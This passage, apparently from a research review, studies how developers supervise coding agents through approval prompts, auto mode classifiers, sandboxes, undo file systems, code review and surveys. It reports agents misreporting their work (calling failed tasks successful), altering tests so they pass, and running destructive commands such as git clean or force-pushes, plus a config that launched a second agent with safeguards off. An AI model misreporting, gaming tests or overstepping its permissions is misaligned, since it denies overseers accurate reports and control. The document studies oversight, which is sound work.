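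Codex needed no more prompts than YoloFS did, because its sandbox also lets commands change project files freely. But Codex's sandbox doesn't keep the old versions of those files, so YoloFS offers better recovery for about the same number of interruptions. Zhong and colleagues didn't compare YoloFS with auto mode, which would probably show the user even fewer prompts.

The researchers ran YoloFS only with Claude Code in these experiments, although they have also connected it to Copilot and Gemini. The tasks were too short to show how many prompts a developer would see in a day, or whether developers would read them more carefully.

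### Effects outside the file system

YoloFS controls files on the user's machine. Zhong and colleagues left databases, web applications and cloud services out of their design and tests. If the user lets a command read a password file, YoloFS doesn't control where the command sends the contents.

*Cordon* (2026) describes a way to delay some of these outside effects. Its system makes local changes on a separate copy and holds outward-facing actions in an outbox. It checks the whole series of actions together before applying or releasing any of them. This could catch the problem Hossain and colleagues studied, where several harmless-looking steps add up to something the user has forbidden. In Cordon's own tests, the system exposed violations that existing defenses had missed and reduced failures with irreversible effects, but modestly increased approvals and delay.

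An outbox suits messages that can wait until the end of the task, but not actions whose results the agent needs for its next step. For example, if the agent has to push a branch so that a server will run the tests, holding back the push delays the rest of the work. A person or a program has to decide whether to allow the push while the agent waits.

### Five conditions for reviewing afterwards

The gaps in these tools suggest five conditions for letting an agent run and correcting its work later. The agent's effects should stay inside a boundary the developer knows, and the developer should have a record of them and be able to reverse them. Someone should be likely to notice a mistake before it spreads, and there should be enough time to review the work. Missing even one condition can cause serious trouble, as the following invented cases show.

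An agent working in a container can also reach a shared test server, which the developer has forgotten. The agent restarts the server to load a new setting. The session log records the restart, one command restores the old setting, and the developer finds the problem at the review an hour later. By then three colleagues have lost the test runs they had in progress. Only the container's boundary failed, but the colleagues who lost work had never agreed to take the risk. The developer should have checked what the container could reach before starting the agent.

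Missing records make recovery slow even when a backup exists. Suppose an agent's script converts measurement files and gets some of the units wrong. The developer notices the same day and has last night's backup, but has corrected many of those files by hand since the backup was made. Comparing the files with the backup shows every difference, but not which ones came from the script. The developer must go through them one by one or restore everything and repeat the day's corrections. A list of the files the script changed, with their earlier contents, would reduce this to a few minutes' work.

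In another project, an agent tries to fix a broken build with `git clean -fdx`, which deletes everything in the folder that Git doesn't track. Within minutes, the developer notices that a folder containing the only copy of a week's experimental results is missing. The developer knows exactly what happened from the command in the log and has all afternoon to deal with it, but can't get the results back.

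The date-handling example shows what happens when nobody notices an altered test. Git records the change, so reversing it takes a minute. But the developer sees that all the tests pass and merges the branch without looking closely at the new expected answer. Three weeks later a customer complains about wrong dates on invoices. Fixing the code still takes a minute, but someone now has to find and correct three weeks of invoices.

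Finally, a developer may be able to find every mistake but not have time to look. Suppose six agents work overnight and each leaves a change that takes 45 minutes to review properly. If the developer starts at nine and the team releases the software at noon, there is time for only four reviews, and two changes are released unreviewed. Running more agents makes this worse because it adds changes to review without giving the developer more time. The developer could leave the unreviewed changes out of the release, but only if nothing else in it depends on them.

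YoloFS helps record and reverse changes to files, and its access rules limit what the agent can reach on the disk. It can't ensure that the user will recognize a bad change or have time to review it.

A developer can apply these conditions to each action instead of choosing one style for the whole session. In the date-handling task, the agent could edit the code and install packages without prompts in a disposable container that holds no credentials and can reach only the package server. The developer would then review the code, especially any changed tests. The push to the shared branch would still need a check beforehand, because it affects a colleague's work and discarding the container wouldn't undo it.

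## Usage records: how people supervise agents in daily work

Usage records come from developers' own projects, where mistakes affect them directly, whereas the experiments with people used invented tasks in which most participants had nothing at stake. Vendors can log every prompt, answer and interruption, and researchers have gathered smaller sets of session logs that developers made public. These records show which style of supervision people choose, but contain little about how closely people paid attention or about harm discovered after the session ended.

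### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) describes how Claude Code users' habits change with experience. Manual approval was still the default when the paper appeared. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

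Interruptions rose too. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. (A turn is the stretch of work from the user's message until the agent stops.)

Both can rise at once because a user who approves every action can reject a bad one, and so rarely needs to interrupt. Without approval prompts, the user has to interrupt the agent while it works. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

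That shift probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Suppose the share of auto-approved sessions rose from 20 to 40 percent, while the interruption rate for each kind of session stayed the same. If both kinds of session have the same number of turns on average, the overall rate would rise from 5 to 9 percent only if users interrupted 21 percent of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1 percent in the others. Such a wide gap is possible, but Anthropic's article doesn't give the two rates separately. It does mention another explanation, that experienced users take on harder tasks that need more human input.

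The newer and more experienced users are also partly different people. The data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have disliked approval prompts from the start. Manual approval was also the default, so some of the increase in auto-approval may come from users finding the setting.

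Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than to correct them. Anthropic had its model Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply context or correct the agent in about 3 percent of turns.

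The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90 percent of turns uninterrupted. The logs don't show whether those users watched the turns and found nothing wrong or weren't watching.

### How long the agent runs and when it asks

Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone caused it and suggests that users were also trusting the agent more and trying more ambitious tasks.

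Developers who review afterwards therefore often do so within a minute of sending the request. A mistake in the code has had little time to spread by then, although 45 seconds is long enough for an agent to force-push. Overnight runs, where reviewing afterwards seems riskiest, are a tiny share of turns.

The agent also stops on its own to ask questions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping, at 35 percent, was to offer a choice between approaches. Only 11 percent of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Most of these questions clarify what the user wants, so they are a poor substitute for a check on dangerous commands. Anthropic adds that the agent may stop at the wrong moments, and that features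 such as plan mode may affect how often it stops.

In an independent dataset, users interrupted the agent more often than it asked for clarification, the reverse of Anthropic's finding. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analyzed almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3 percent of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 percent, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Baumann and colleagues call the low rate of questions surprising and don't explain it. Their developers were early adopters, and most of their sessions took place after Anthropic's study, so the two groups may have worked differently. Turn lengths were similar to those in Anthropic's study, with a median of about 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes. Because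 the two sources disagree, users can't safely assume that an agent running unprompted will ask when it is unsure.

### Most corrections come after the agent has stopped

Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent's result, rejected it or reported a failure after about 46 percent of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted the agent. These developers usually supervised an agent by letting it finish a short piece of work before objecting.

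Users also threw away much of the agent's code, committing only 59 percent of it. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code, 65 percent of its code survived, which could mean that the code was better or that users looked at it less carefully. There is some reason to suspect that users were less careful, because a security scanner found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 committed lines in those sessions, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 when people wrote everything. Users pushed back about equally often in all three cases, so the amount of pushback is a poor measure of what they catch.

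For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a model to search 20,574 sessions, including some from an early release of Baumann and colleagues' data. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 90.5 percent of these episodes, the result was added effort or lost trust rather than irreversible damage.

This evidence favors correcting mistakes afterwards, but it covers only problems that developers noticed and complained about in the conversation. It leaves out damage that nobody noticed and cases where a developer silently rejected the work or fixed the code by hand. The severity ratings are also rough. On a sample of 100 episodes, the model's rating matched the experts' agreed answer only 64 percent of the time.

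In 22.6 percent of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work, for instance by saying that a failed task had succeeded. Tang and colleagues found that this problem made up a growing share of episodes even as the overall rate fell. A developer who reviews afterwards should therefore start with the changed files and the test output, and check the agent's closing summary against them.

Anthropic's February study includes another estimate of how often agents take actions that can't be undone. In a sample of almost a million tool calls from its API, Claude judged 0.8 percent to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Only about half of the sample was software engineering. If coding sessions had the same share, a session with 200 tool calls would contain one or two irreversible actions. Most of the agent's work could wait for later review, but a long session would usually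 include an action that couldn't.

### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Anthropic reported in an article from the launch of auto mode that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. A later article put the figure at 97 percent by August 2026. Neither article explains how Anthropic chose its sample. The rate may have risen because agents proposed fewer unwanted actions or because users became less careful. The group of users who still saw prompts may also have changed, since by then anyone who wanted fewer prompts could use auto mode.

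Anthropic takes the 97 percent as a sign that many users click through without reading. The rate alone can't show this. If one call in 1,000 is harmful, a user who reads every prompt and refuses only the harmful calls will approve 99.9 percent of calls, compared with 100 percent for a user who approves everything without looking.

At that rate of harm, Claude Code users refused 30 times as many prompts as the careful user would. They must have refused mostly actions that were unwanted but harmless. To measure inattention, researchers need to know which prompts were dangerous, as they knew in the experiment where testers approved most of the planted commands. Response times would also help, because nobody can read a long shell script in half a second, but Anthropic's articles don't report them.

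Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of prompts. Anthropic interprets this difference as evidence that people scrutinize plans more, and the high rejection rate does suggest that they read them. However, a plan contains many decisions. If a user had a 3 percent chance of objecting to each of 16 independent decisions, they would reject 39 percent of plans, so users might give each decision the same scrutiny in both cases. It is also easy to reject a plan, since the agent hasn't done any work on it yet, and a rejection may only be a request for a small change. Even if users give each decision no extra scrutiny, plan approval is efficient because they consider many decisions in one interruption.

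Users' settings are better evidence that they want fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written at least one allow rule for shell commands by hand. Many of these rules are broad enough to let the agent run any code. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent have a rule such as one allowing every command that begins with `python`. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users, in which case nearly everyone with a rule has a very broad one, or only of those who wrote a rule, in which case about a quarter of all active users do.

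25 percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62 percent of users had at some point used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.

Trębacz and colleagues report the same habit at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file contained a standing permission to start a second Codex session with its safeguards switched off. Many OpenAI staff have since moved to Auto-review, a reviewing agent. By the end of April 2026, it accounted for most of the company's internal use of the Codex desktop app, measured in tokens (the units of text a model processes).

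The 97 percent figure leaves out sessions in bypass mode and commands covered by an allow rule, which get the least supervision. Many users in manual mode were therefore asked to approve only some of the agent's commands.

### Comparing harm under manual approval and auto mode

Anthropic's August article also compares how often serious harm occurred in the two modes. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data for training and analysis. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the action and on how explicitly the user had asked for it. On the severity scale, 0 meant a fully reversible change to local files, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

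Among flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those under manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The share was also higher under manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. Users who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes by hand would have put their most dangerous work in the manual group. The bias could also go the other way, because users who leave the agent running for hours in auto mode give it more chances per session to do harm.

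The restriction to flagged sessions is a bigger problem. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the auto mode ones. At Anthropic's rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall. Auto mode's advantage disappears once the pipeline flags its sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic doesn't publish how often it flagged either kind or how many sessions it graded. With 200 graded sessions in each group, the difference could just about be due to chance, while with 1,000 that would be very unlikely.

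The grading adds more uncertainty because Anthropic doesn't say whether people checked the model's grades or whether the model could tell which mode a session used. This could affect the result because the model had to judge what the user had asked for. In a manual session, the user may have approved the action that did the damage, and it is debatable whether approving an action counts as asking for it.

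Finally, manual mode as people use it is much looser than approval of every action. Some of the harmful commands may have run under a broad allow rule, without any prompt. The comparison is consistent with the experiment in which the classifier blocked far more planted commands than the testers refused, but it doesn't show how much safer auto mode is, or that it is safer than a developer who reads each command and has no broad rules. Anthropic could get better evidence from its own records. In August it made auto mode the default on some plans but left it optional for other customers for the time being, so it could compare how the rate of harm across all sessions changed afterwards in each group.

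False alarms alone could explain the block rate that the article reports for Gusto, a company that uses auto mode. The classifier blocked at least one action in about 10 percent of Gusto's sessions since mid-May, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at the false alarm rate of 0.4 percent that Anthropic measured earlier, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10 percent chance of at least one block.

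### More code for each reviewer

Auto mode may also increase developers' output. Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers, auto mode users ship about 25 percent more pull requests. The article omits the comparison group and the period. If the comparison is with everyone else, the difference may predate auto mode, since prolific developers gain the most from fewer prompts and so have more reason to use it.

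*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one software company, reports that developers who adopted AI tools early were producing far more pull requests than their colleagues even before adoption, by nearly two standard deviations. The study therefore compares each developer's output before and after adoption, and removes company-wide trends by using colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

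In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. He et al. attribute a smaller increase, 1.46 times, to the AI tools. That estimate is also uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them.

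By the end, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The average load per reviewer therefore roughly doubled, and the typical pull request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with a review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
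| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Given the growth in volume, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, slightly faster than the number of reviewers, so reviewers weren't doing less work. But the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. Reviewers also handled part of the extra load by approving without comment, and these approvals roughly doubled for the median reviewer. As with approved permission prompts, the record doesn't show whether anyone read the code.

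He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The merge rate fell slightly, though they describe it as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change also fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

This is only weak reassurance for a team that reviews afterwards. The merge rate means less when a program does more of the reviewing. Code is reversed only after somebody notices a problem, so the reversal rate could stay flat because the code is as good as before or because fewer people are looking for faults. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is harder to maintain. The study also doesn't record whether developers approved their agents' actions, so it can't show whether any one style of supervision caused the pressure on reviewers.

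The company kept changes moving by sending fewer of them through careful review. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, while the figure for all pull requests came back down from its own peak. The condition for reviewing afterwards that the company did not meet was having enough time. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can skip human review.

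In open-source projects, the amount of review seems to depend on who runs the agents. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person together with an AI tool closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organizations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI use. The rate was typically 8 points lower for pull requests with such traces, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. For contributors who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30 percent, but it had already been only about 50 percent in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written pull requests.

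## Interviews and surveys: what developers say they check

Usage records don't show whether developers read approval prompts or what would change their decisions, so researchers have to ask them. Developers may misremember their habits or describe better ones than they have, so their answers are most useful when researchers can compare them with usage records.

### Before, during and after the agent's work

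For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the developers, because developers elsewhere hesitated to discuss confidential work. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents every day.

Some participants controlled the agent in advance, for instance by listing things it must never delete or maintaining a file of standing instructions about the project. Others kept the default settings. Participants also planned with the agent by questioning its proposed design, dividing the work into small pieces, or writing the most important lines of code themselves as a guide. They rarely monitored the agent while it worked. They discussed reviewing the result afterwards more than any other kind of supervision.

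Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that joint planning helps explain why live monitoring was rare, since a small, well-defined task finishes quickly and leaves little to watch. Correcting the agent mid-task also worked badly for some participants. One found that the agent didn't recover, and preferred to stop it, improve the request and start again.

Participants reviewed code more or less closely depending on its purpose. One read and approved every line that went into a larger system, because colleagues made decisions based on that developer's knowledge of how the system worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration.

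The interviewer asked what participants did before, during and after the agent's work, so the division into stages partly reflects the questions. The interviews took place before auto mode and Auto-review existed. Participants also gave their agents fairly small tasks, and live monitoring may matter more to developers whose agents work for hours.

### Four shortcuts in review

Participants had too much code to review thoroughly, and Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts they used. At first, one researcher considered the shortcuts risky and another considered them a way of coping. The team settled on describing them as imperfect but necessary.

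Some participants judged the work by its plan. One read the plan and the final result and didn't care what the agent did in between. Judging by the plan fails when the agent departs from it or carries it out badly. In the date-handling example, a plan to fix the code, install a package and push the result would have looked fine, but the agent made all three mistakes after the planning stage.

Many participants relied on passing tests. One argued that nobody would need to read the code if the tests were good enough and people reviewed them and took full responsibility for them. This is hard to achieve because the tests have to cover everything the developer wanted, including things nobody wrote down, and the agent must not have weakened them.

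Participants also commonly skimmed the names of new functions, the agent's explanations and its closing summary for anything that looked wrong. But faulty code often looks reasonable, and if the agent misunderstood the request, its explanation may match its code even though both are wrong.

Participants tended to trust the agent when they worked with unfamiliar technology, where they were least able to notice its mistakes. One participant, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, shipped a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that the code looked right. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Agreement is good evidence only if the agents make different mistakes. If each is wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1 percent of the time. If they share half their errors, both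 will be wrong at least 5 percent of the time.

All four shortcuts are ways to judge the code or the agent's account of it. A developer who relied on them would probably not notice if an installed package read an SSH key.

### Sheridan's five stages and Park's seven

Engineers studied the supervision of automatic systems long before coding agents existed. Thomas Sheridan's theory of human supervisory control, developed for systems such as aircraft autopilots and industrial robots, divides the supervisor's work into five stages: planning the task, teaching the machine by turning the plan into commands, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. After intervening, the supervisor can go straight back to teaching, with revised commands. When the task is complete, the supervisor uses the lessons in the next plan.

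Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, adapted this theory to coding agents. They watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects with their usual agents for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervised the agents. The result has seven stages: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets.

| Sheridan's stage | What happens with a coding agent |
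|---|---|
| Plan | The developer writes down the goal, limits and success criteria in ordinary language |
| Teach | The plan itself serves as the first instruction, so Teach now means a corrective prompt after a review |
| Monitor | The developer watches (Monitor) or does something else (Wait), then assesses the finished work (Review) |
| Intervene | The developer sends a correction (Teach) or changes the code by hand (Manual Fix) |
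| Learn | The developer records lessons in files that guide the agent next time (Update Assets) |

Developers often go through several rounds of planning before they let the agent start. While it works, they alternate between watching and waiting, and if they see a fundamental probl，they stop the agent and return to the plan. After the agent finishes, they review the result. If it needs changes, they prompt the agent again or fix it by hand, then review it again, until they are satisfied.

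Approving individual actions is not a stage in this model. Participants may have treated permission prompts as part of monitoring, or switched most of them off. Either way, the workflow Park and colleagues describe is mainly planning beforehand and reviewing afterwards.

To see where developers put their effort, Park and colleagues then studied 102 Reddit threads that developers posted between May and August 2026. Many developers spent more time on planning to have less to monitor and correct. Some told the agent what it must not change as well as what to build. One recommended defining "done" in a single line, so that anything the agent did beyond it was clearly unnecessary.

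Others had more agents do the checking. Some preferred a reviewing agent from a different company, because models from the same company might miss the same problems, while others ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity. Developers also turned corrections they kept repeating into permanent checks. For example, one set up a hook, a program that the harness runs at a fixed point, to run the most relevant test after every edit, so the agent got immediate feedback when it broke something. The hook runs every time, even in a long session, when an agent can overlook a written instruction.

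Review was still the most common topic in these discussions. In the 30 threads that Park and colleagues analyzed first, 33 percent of the 1,114 relevant excerpts were about review, 18 percent about planning and 7 percent about monitoring. These figures show how often people wrote about each activity, which may not reflect how much time they spent on it. The researchers chose the threads in which a model had found the most excerpts about supervision, so the sample over-represents developers who think about it a lot.

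Park and colleagues did not test whether the shift to planning leads to better software. One developer claimed that agents with a good plan could run for days and produce clean code, but nobody checked that code. Better evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues' experiment, in which intermediate checks saved the most time when the agent's mistake came early. The method may also have influenced the seven stages, because participants learned about Sheridan's stages before drawing their own.

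### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues asked the same 203 developers about code review and action approval, so their answers about the two can be compared directly. They collected the answers in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and a paid survey service. They excluded 380 of the 583 submissions, mostly because these arrived implausibly fast. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents lived in the United States.

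Among the careful code reviewers, 61 percent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other respondents, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Careful code review was therefore a poor predictor of how a developer would treat a permission prompt. But respondents who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of what changed, were less likely to skip close review of four risky kinds of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings.

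Approving without close review makes sense for a familiar test command, which is why Wu and colleagues describe it as a habit. It is harder to defend for reading passwords and other sensitive files, which 21 percent of respondents often approved this way. Only 20 percent said they logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would have trouble finding out later what they had approved.

Respondents also rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as planning, testing and writing documentation. Wu and colleagues conclude that autonomy depends much more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variance in the ratings, while differences between activities explained 2.1 percent.

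However, the remaining 70.3 percent includes measurement error and each developer's own pattern of trusting agents with some activities more than others. The developers' share may also be too high because one person's rating of 4 may mean the same as another's 3. The result also doesn't show that developers ignore risk, since testing and documentation can each involve both harmless and dangerous commands. The survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* asked about actions instead of activities, and 76.6 percent of respondents said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

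Across their sample, Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions more loosely and were no more likely to use other safeguards, such as restricted access. This weakens the argument that experienced users replace approval with better methods, though some surely do.

Among respondents aware of at least one security or privacy incident or concerning practice, 70 percent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents, with the odds of such approval 2.76 times as high in the group that knew of incidents (95 percent interval from 1.32 to 5.78). This adjustment matters because heavy users may hear about more incidents and also face more prompts.

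Developers who approve loosely may run into more problems, and some respondents may tend to choose more options in every question, so the result doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. But it does make it doubtful that warning developers about past accidents will be enough to change how they answer prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also reported looser approval than others for six of the seven kinds of action.

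### The mental load of supervision

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83 percent of respondents said that agents reduced their workload, but 63 percent found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both. They most often gave these ratings to understanding code they hadn't written (59 percent), keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58 percent), and dealing with uncertainty about whether the work was correct and complete (57 percent).

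Wu and colleagues connect this to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of automation*, which argued that automation can leave people with the hardest part of a job, monitoring a system they no longer operate. Bainbridge also noted that people get less practice at catching failures as a system fails less often. By this reasoning, a coding agent that makes fewer mistakes also leaves its user less prepared to correct them.

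Most of the heaviest demands come from reviewing afterwards. Sixty-nine percent of respondents agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. Half admitted that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who do this can still reverse a change, but they are unlikely to notice that it needs reversing.

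Permission prompts also add to the load. Respondents who found prompts and other interruptions more demanding were more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand, though the correlation is weak (0.22) and the survey can't show which causes which. If interruptions do tire developers, prompts may weaken both code review and later approvals.

Before designing the Hedwig agent, Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 engineers, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. The most common worry was subtle bugs that pass review (13 of 21), followed by losing understanding of the code (12 of 21). These problems may build up over time, since developers who understand less of a project will find it harder to spot a subtle bug in the next change. Some developers in Park and colleagues' Reddit threads tried to prevent this by still writing difficult parts themselves.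 One periodically rewrote a risky function without the agent to remember how the system fit together.

### What would persuade developers to grant more autonomy

Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy, and sorted 175 written answers into four categories. An answer could belong to more than one.

| What developers wanted | Share of answers | Examples |
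|---|---|---|
| Reliable agents | 66% | Gets the work right, checks it, knows the project |
| Observable agents | 35% | Shows what it did and why, asks instead of guessing |
| Bounded agents | 34% | Works within permissions and limits on sensitive data |
| Reversible work | 19% | Offers rollback, saved states and sandboxes |

In the break-even condition, a more reliable agent lowers the chance that an action is harmful, while boundaries and reversibility reduce the work of repairing the harm. A good record of the agent's actions makes mistakes easier to find and checks quicker. Developers mentioned reliability most often, but 59 percent of the answers mentioned at least one of the other three. Reliability can't replace them when a single error could destroy a production database.

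These three categories match the conditions for reviewing afterwards that concern boundaries, records and reversal. No category covers the other conditions, which are that somebody is likely to notice a mistake in time and has enough time to review. The question was about agents, so respondents may not have thought to mention their own working hours. Reversibility may rank last because developers can already undo code changes with Git and thought first of what they lacked.

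*Let the Agent Do It?* asked more specific questions, in interviews with 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then in a survey of 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 82.2 percent were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 81.3 percent when the access was clearly limited. Nearly all (98.1 percent) were more willing to allow read-only access. More than half (56.1 percent) would never grant an agent administrator rights, and 23.4 percent would never let it delete anything.

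The preference for isolated environments is sensible, but it doesn't show how many developers use one. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 53 percent said they restricted their agents' access in some way. Isolation can also make developers less attentive, as it did for three interviewees in *Let the Agent Do It?*, who paid less attention to requests when the agent worked in a controlled environment. That is reasonable if the environment is fully isolated, but it makes a forgotten connection to a shared server more dangerous, because developers are less likely to notice it.

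Of the 21 engineers in Shukla and colleagues' survey, 11 preferred that agents check in at key milestones, and 2 wanted check-ins only when something risky or unexpected happened. The sample is small, so the true share who prefer milestones could be anywhere from about 30 to 74 percent. In Wu and colleagues' larger sample, 65 percent wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted them to check in when instructions were ambiguous. Milestone check-ins suit questions about the direction of the work, but an agent can do something risky, such as a forced push, between milestones.

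### Comparing stated habits with records

Some answers fit the usage records well. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65 percent), and only 34 percent stepped in because of a risky command. Similarly, missing context and corrections were the largest group of interruptions in Anthropic's records. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 22.4 percent of respondents said they refused to give blanket permission, which is plausible because 38 percent of Claude Code users had never used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.

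Other answers are consistent with the records, despite appearing to conflict with them. Fifty-seven percent of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, whereas logged users interrupted fewer than one turn in ten. But a developer who interrupts 5 percent of turns has a 92 percent chance of interrupting at least once in 50 turns, and can truthfully claim to intervene when needed. The survey answer is evidence that people intervene, but how often they do so has to be measured from the logs.

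Developers' claims about their own attention are the least reliable. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, but on another question 70.1 percent of the same group said they paid close attention to permissions. The difference probably comes from the questions' wording and answer options, so neither figure is a good measure of how many people read their prompts.

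Anthropic's 97 percent approval rate can't show whether developers read as carefully as they say, because it covers mostly harmless prompts. The experiment with planted commands is a better comparison. If 47.7 percent of the paid testers had read carefully and nobody else had refused a dangerous command, the careful readers would have refused only 29 percent of the dangerous commands they saw. Either the testers were less careful than the survey respondents claim to be, or people who believe they read carefully still miss many dangerous commands.

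People can also be wrong about things they have no reason to hide. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had sped them up, although they took 19 percent longer with them. Since developers can misjudge their own speed, the fact that 83 percent reported a lighter workload is weak evidence of time saved. The study used early-2025 tools, so it doesn't show that current agents slow people down.

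Respondents have more reason to exaggerate their care than their carelessness, so their admissions deserve more weight. A third of respondents in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and the true share is probably higher. Among careful code reviewers, 61 percent said they often approved actions without close review, which may also be an underestimate. Answers about particular kinds of action are even less reliable, because developers who don't read a prompt can't know whether it was for access to a password file.

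Developers may also have granted access that they say they would refuse. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 61.7 percent of respondents said they would never let an agent access sensitive data. But agents in Claude Code's auto mode, for example, can read files without a check. Unless these developers have blocked the files with a rule or a sandbox, their agents may already be able to read sensitive data without asking.

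## Incident reports: what went wrong and what was recovered

Incident reports describe cases in which an agent damaged sensitive files or a live database. They often cover what happened after the session ended, including when the user discovered the damage and whether they recovered the data. This makes them the best evidence on recovery, but they can't show how often accidents happen, because people don't file reports about sessions that went well.

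### 290 reports of damaged and leaked files

Zhong and colleagues based the design of YoloFS, their file system with undo, on a study of 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were issues on GitHub, where users report bugs, 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a public list of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

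The researchers sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits (in which somebody demonstrated an attack) and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated harm. They defined their categories by analyzing 100 reports by hand. An agent then labeled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its labels. Their results on damage and recovery cover the 207 incidents and exploits, leaving out cases where the relevant fact was unknown.

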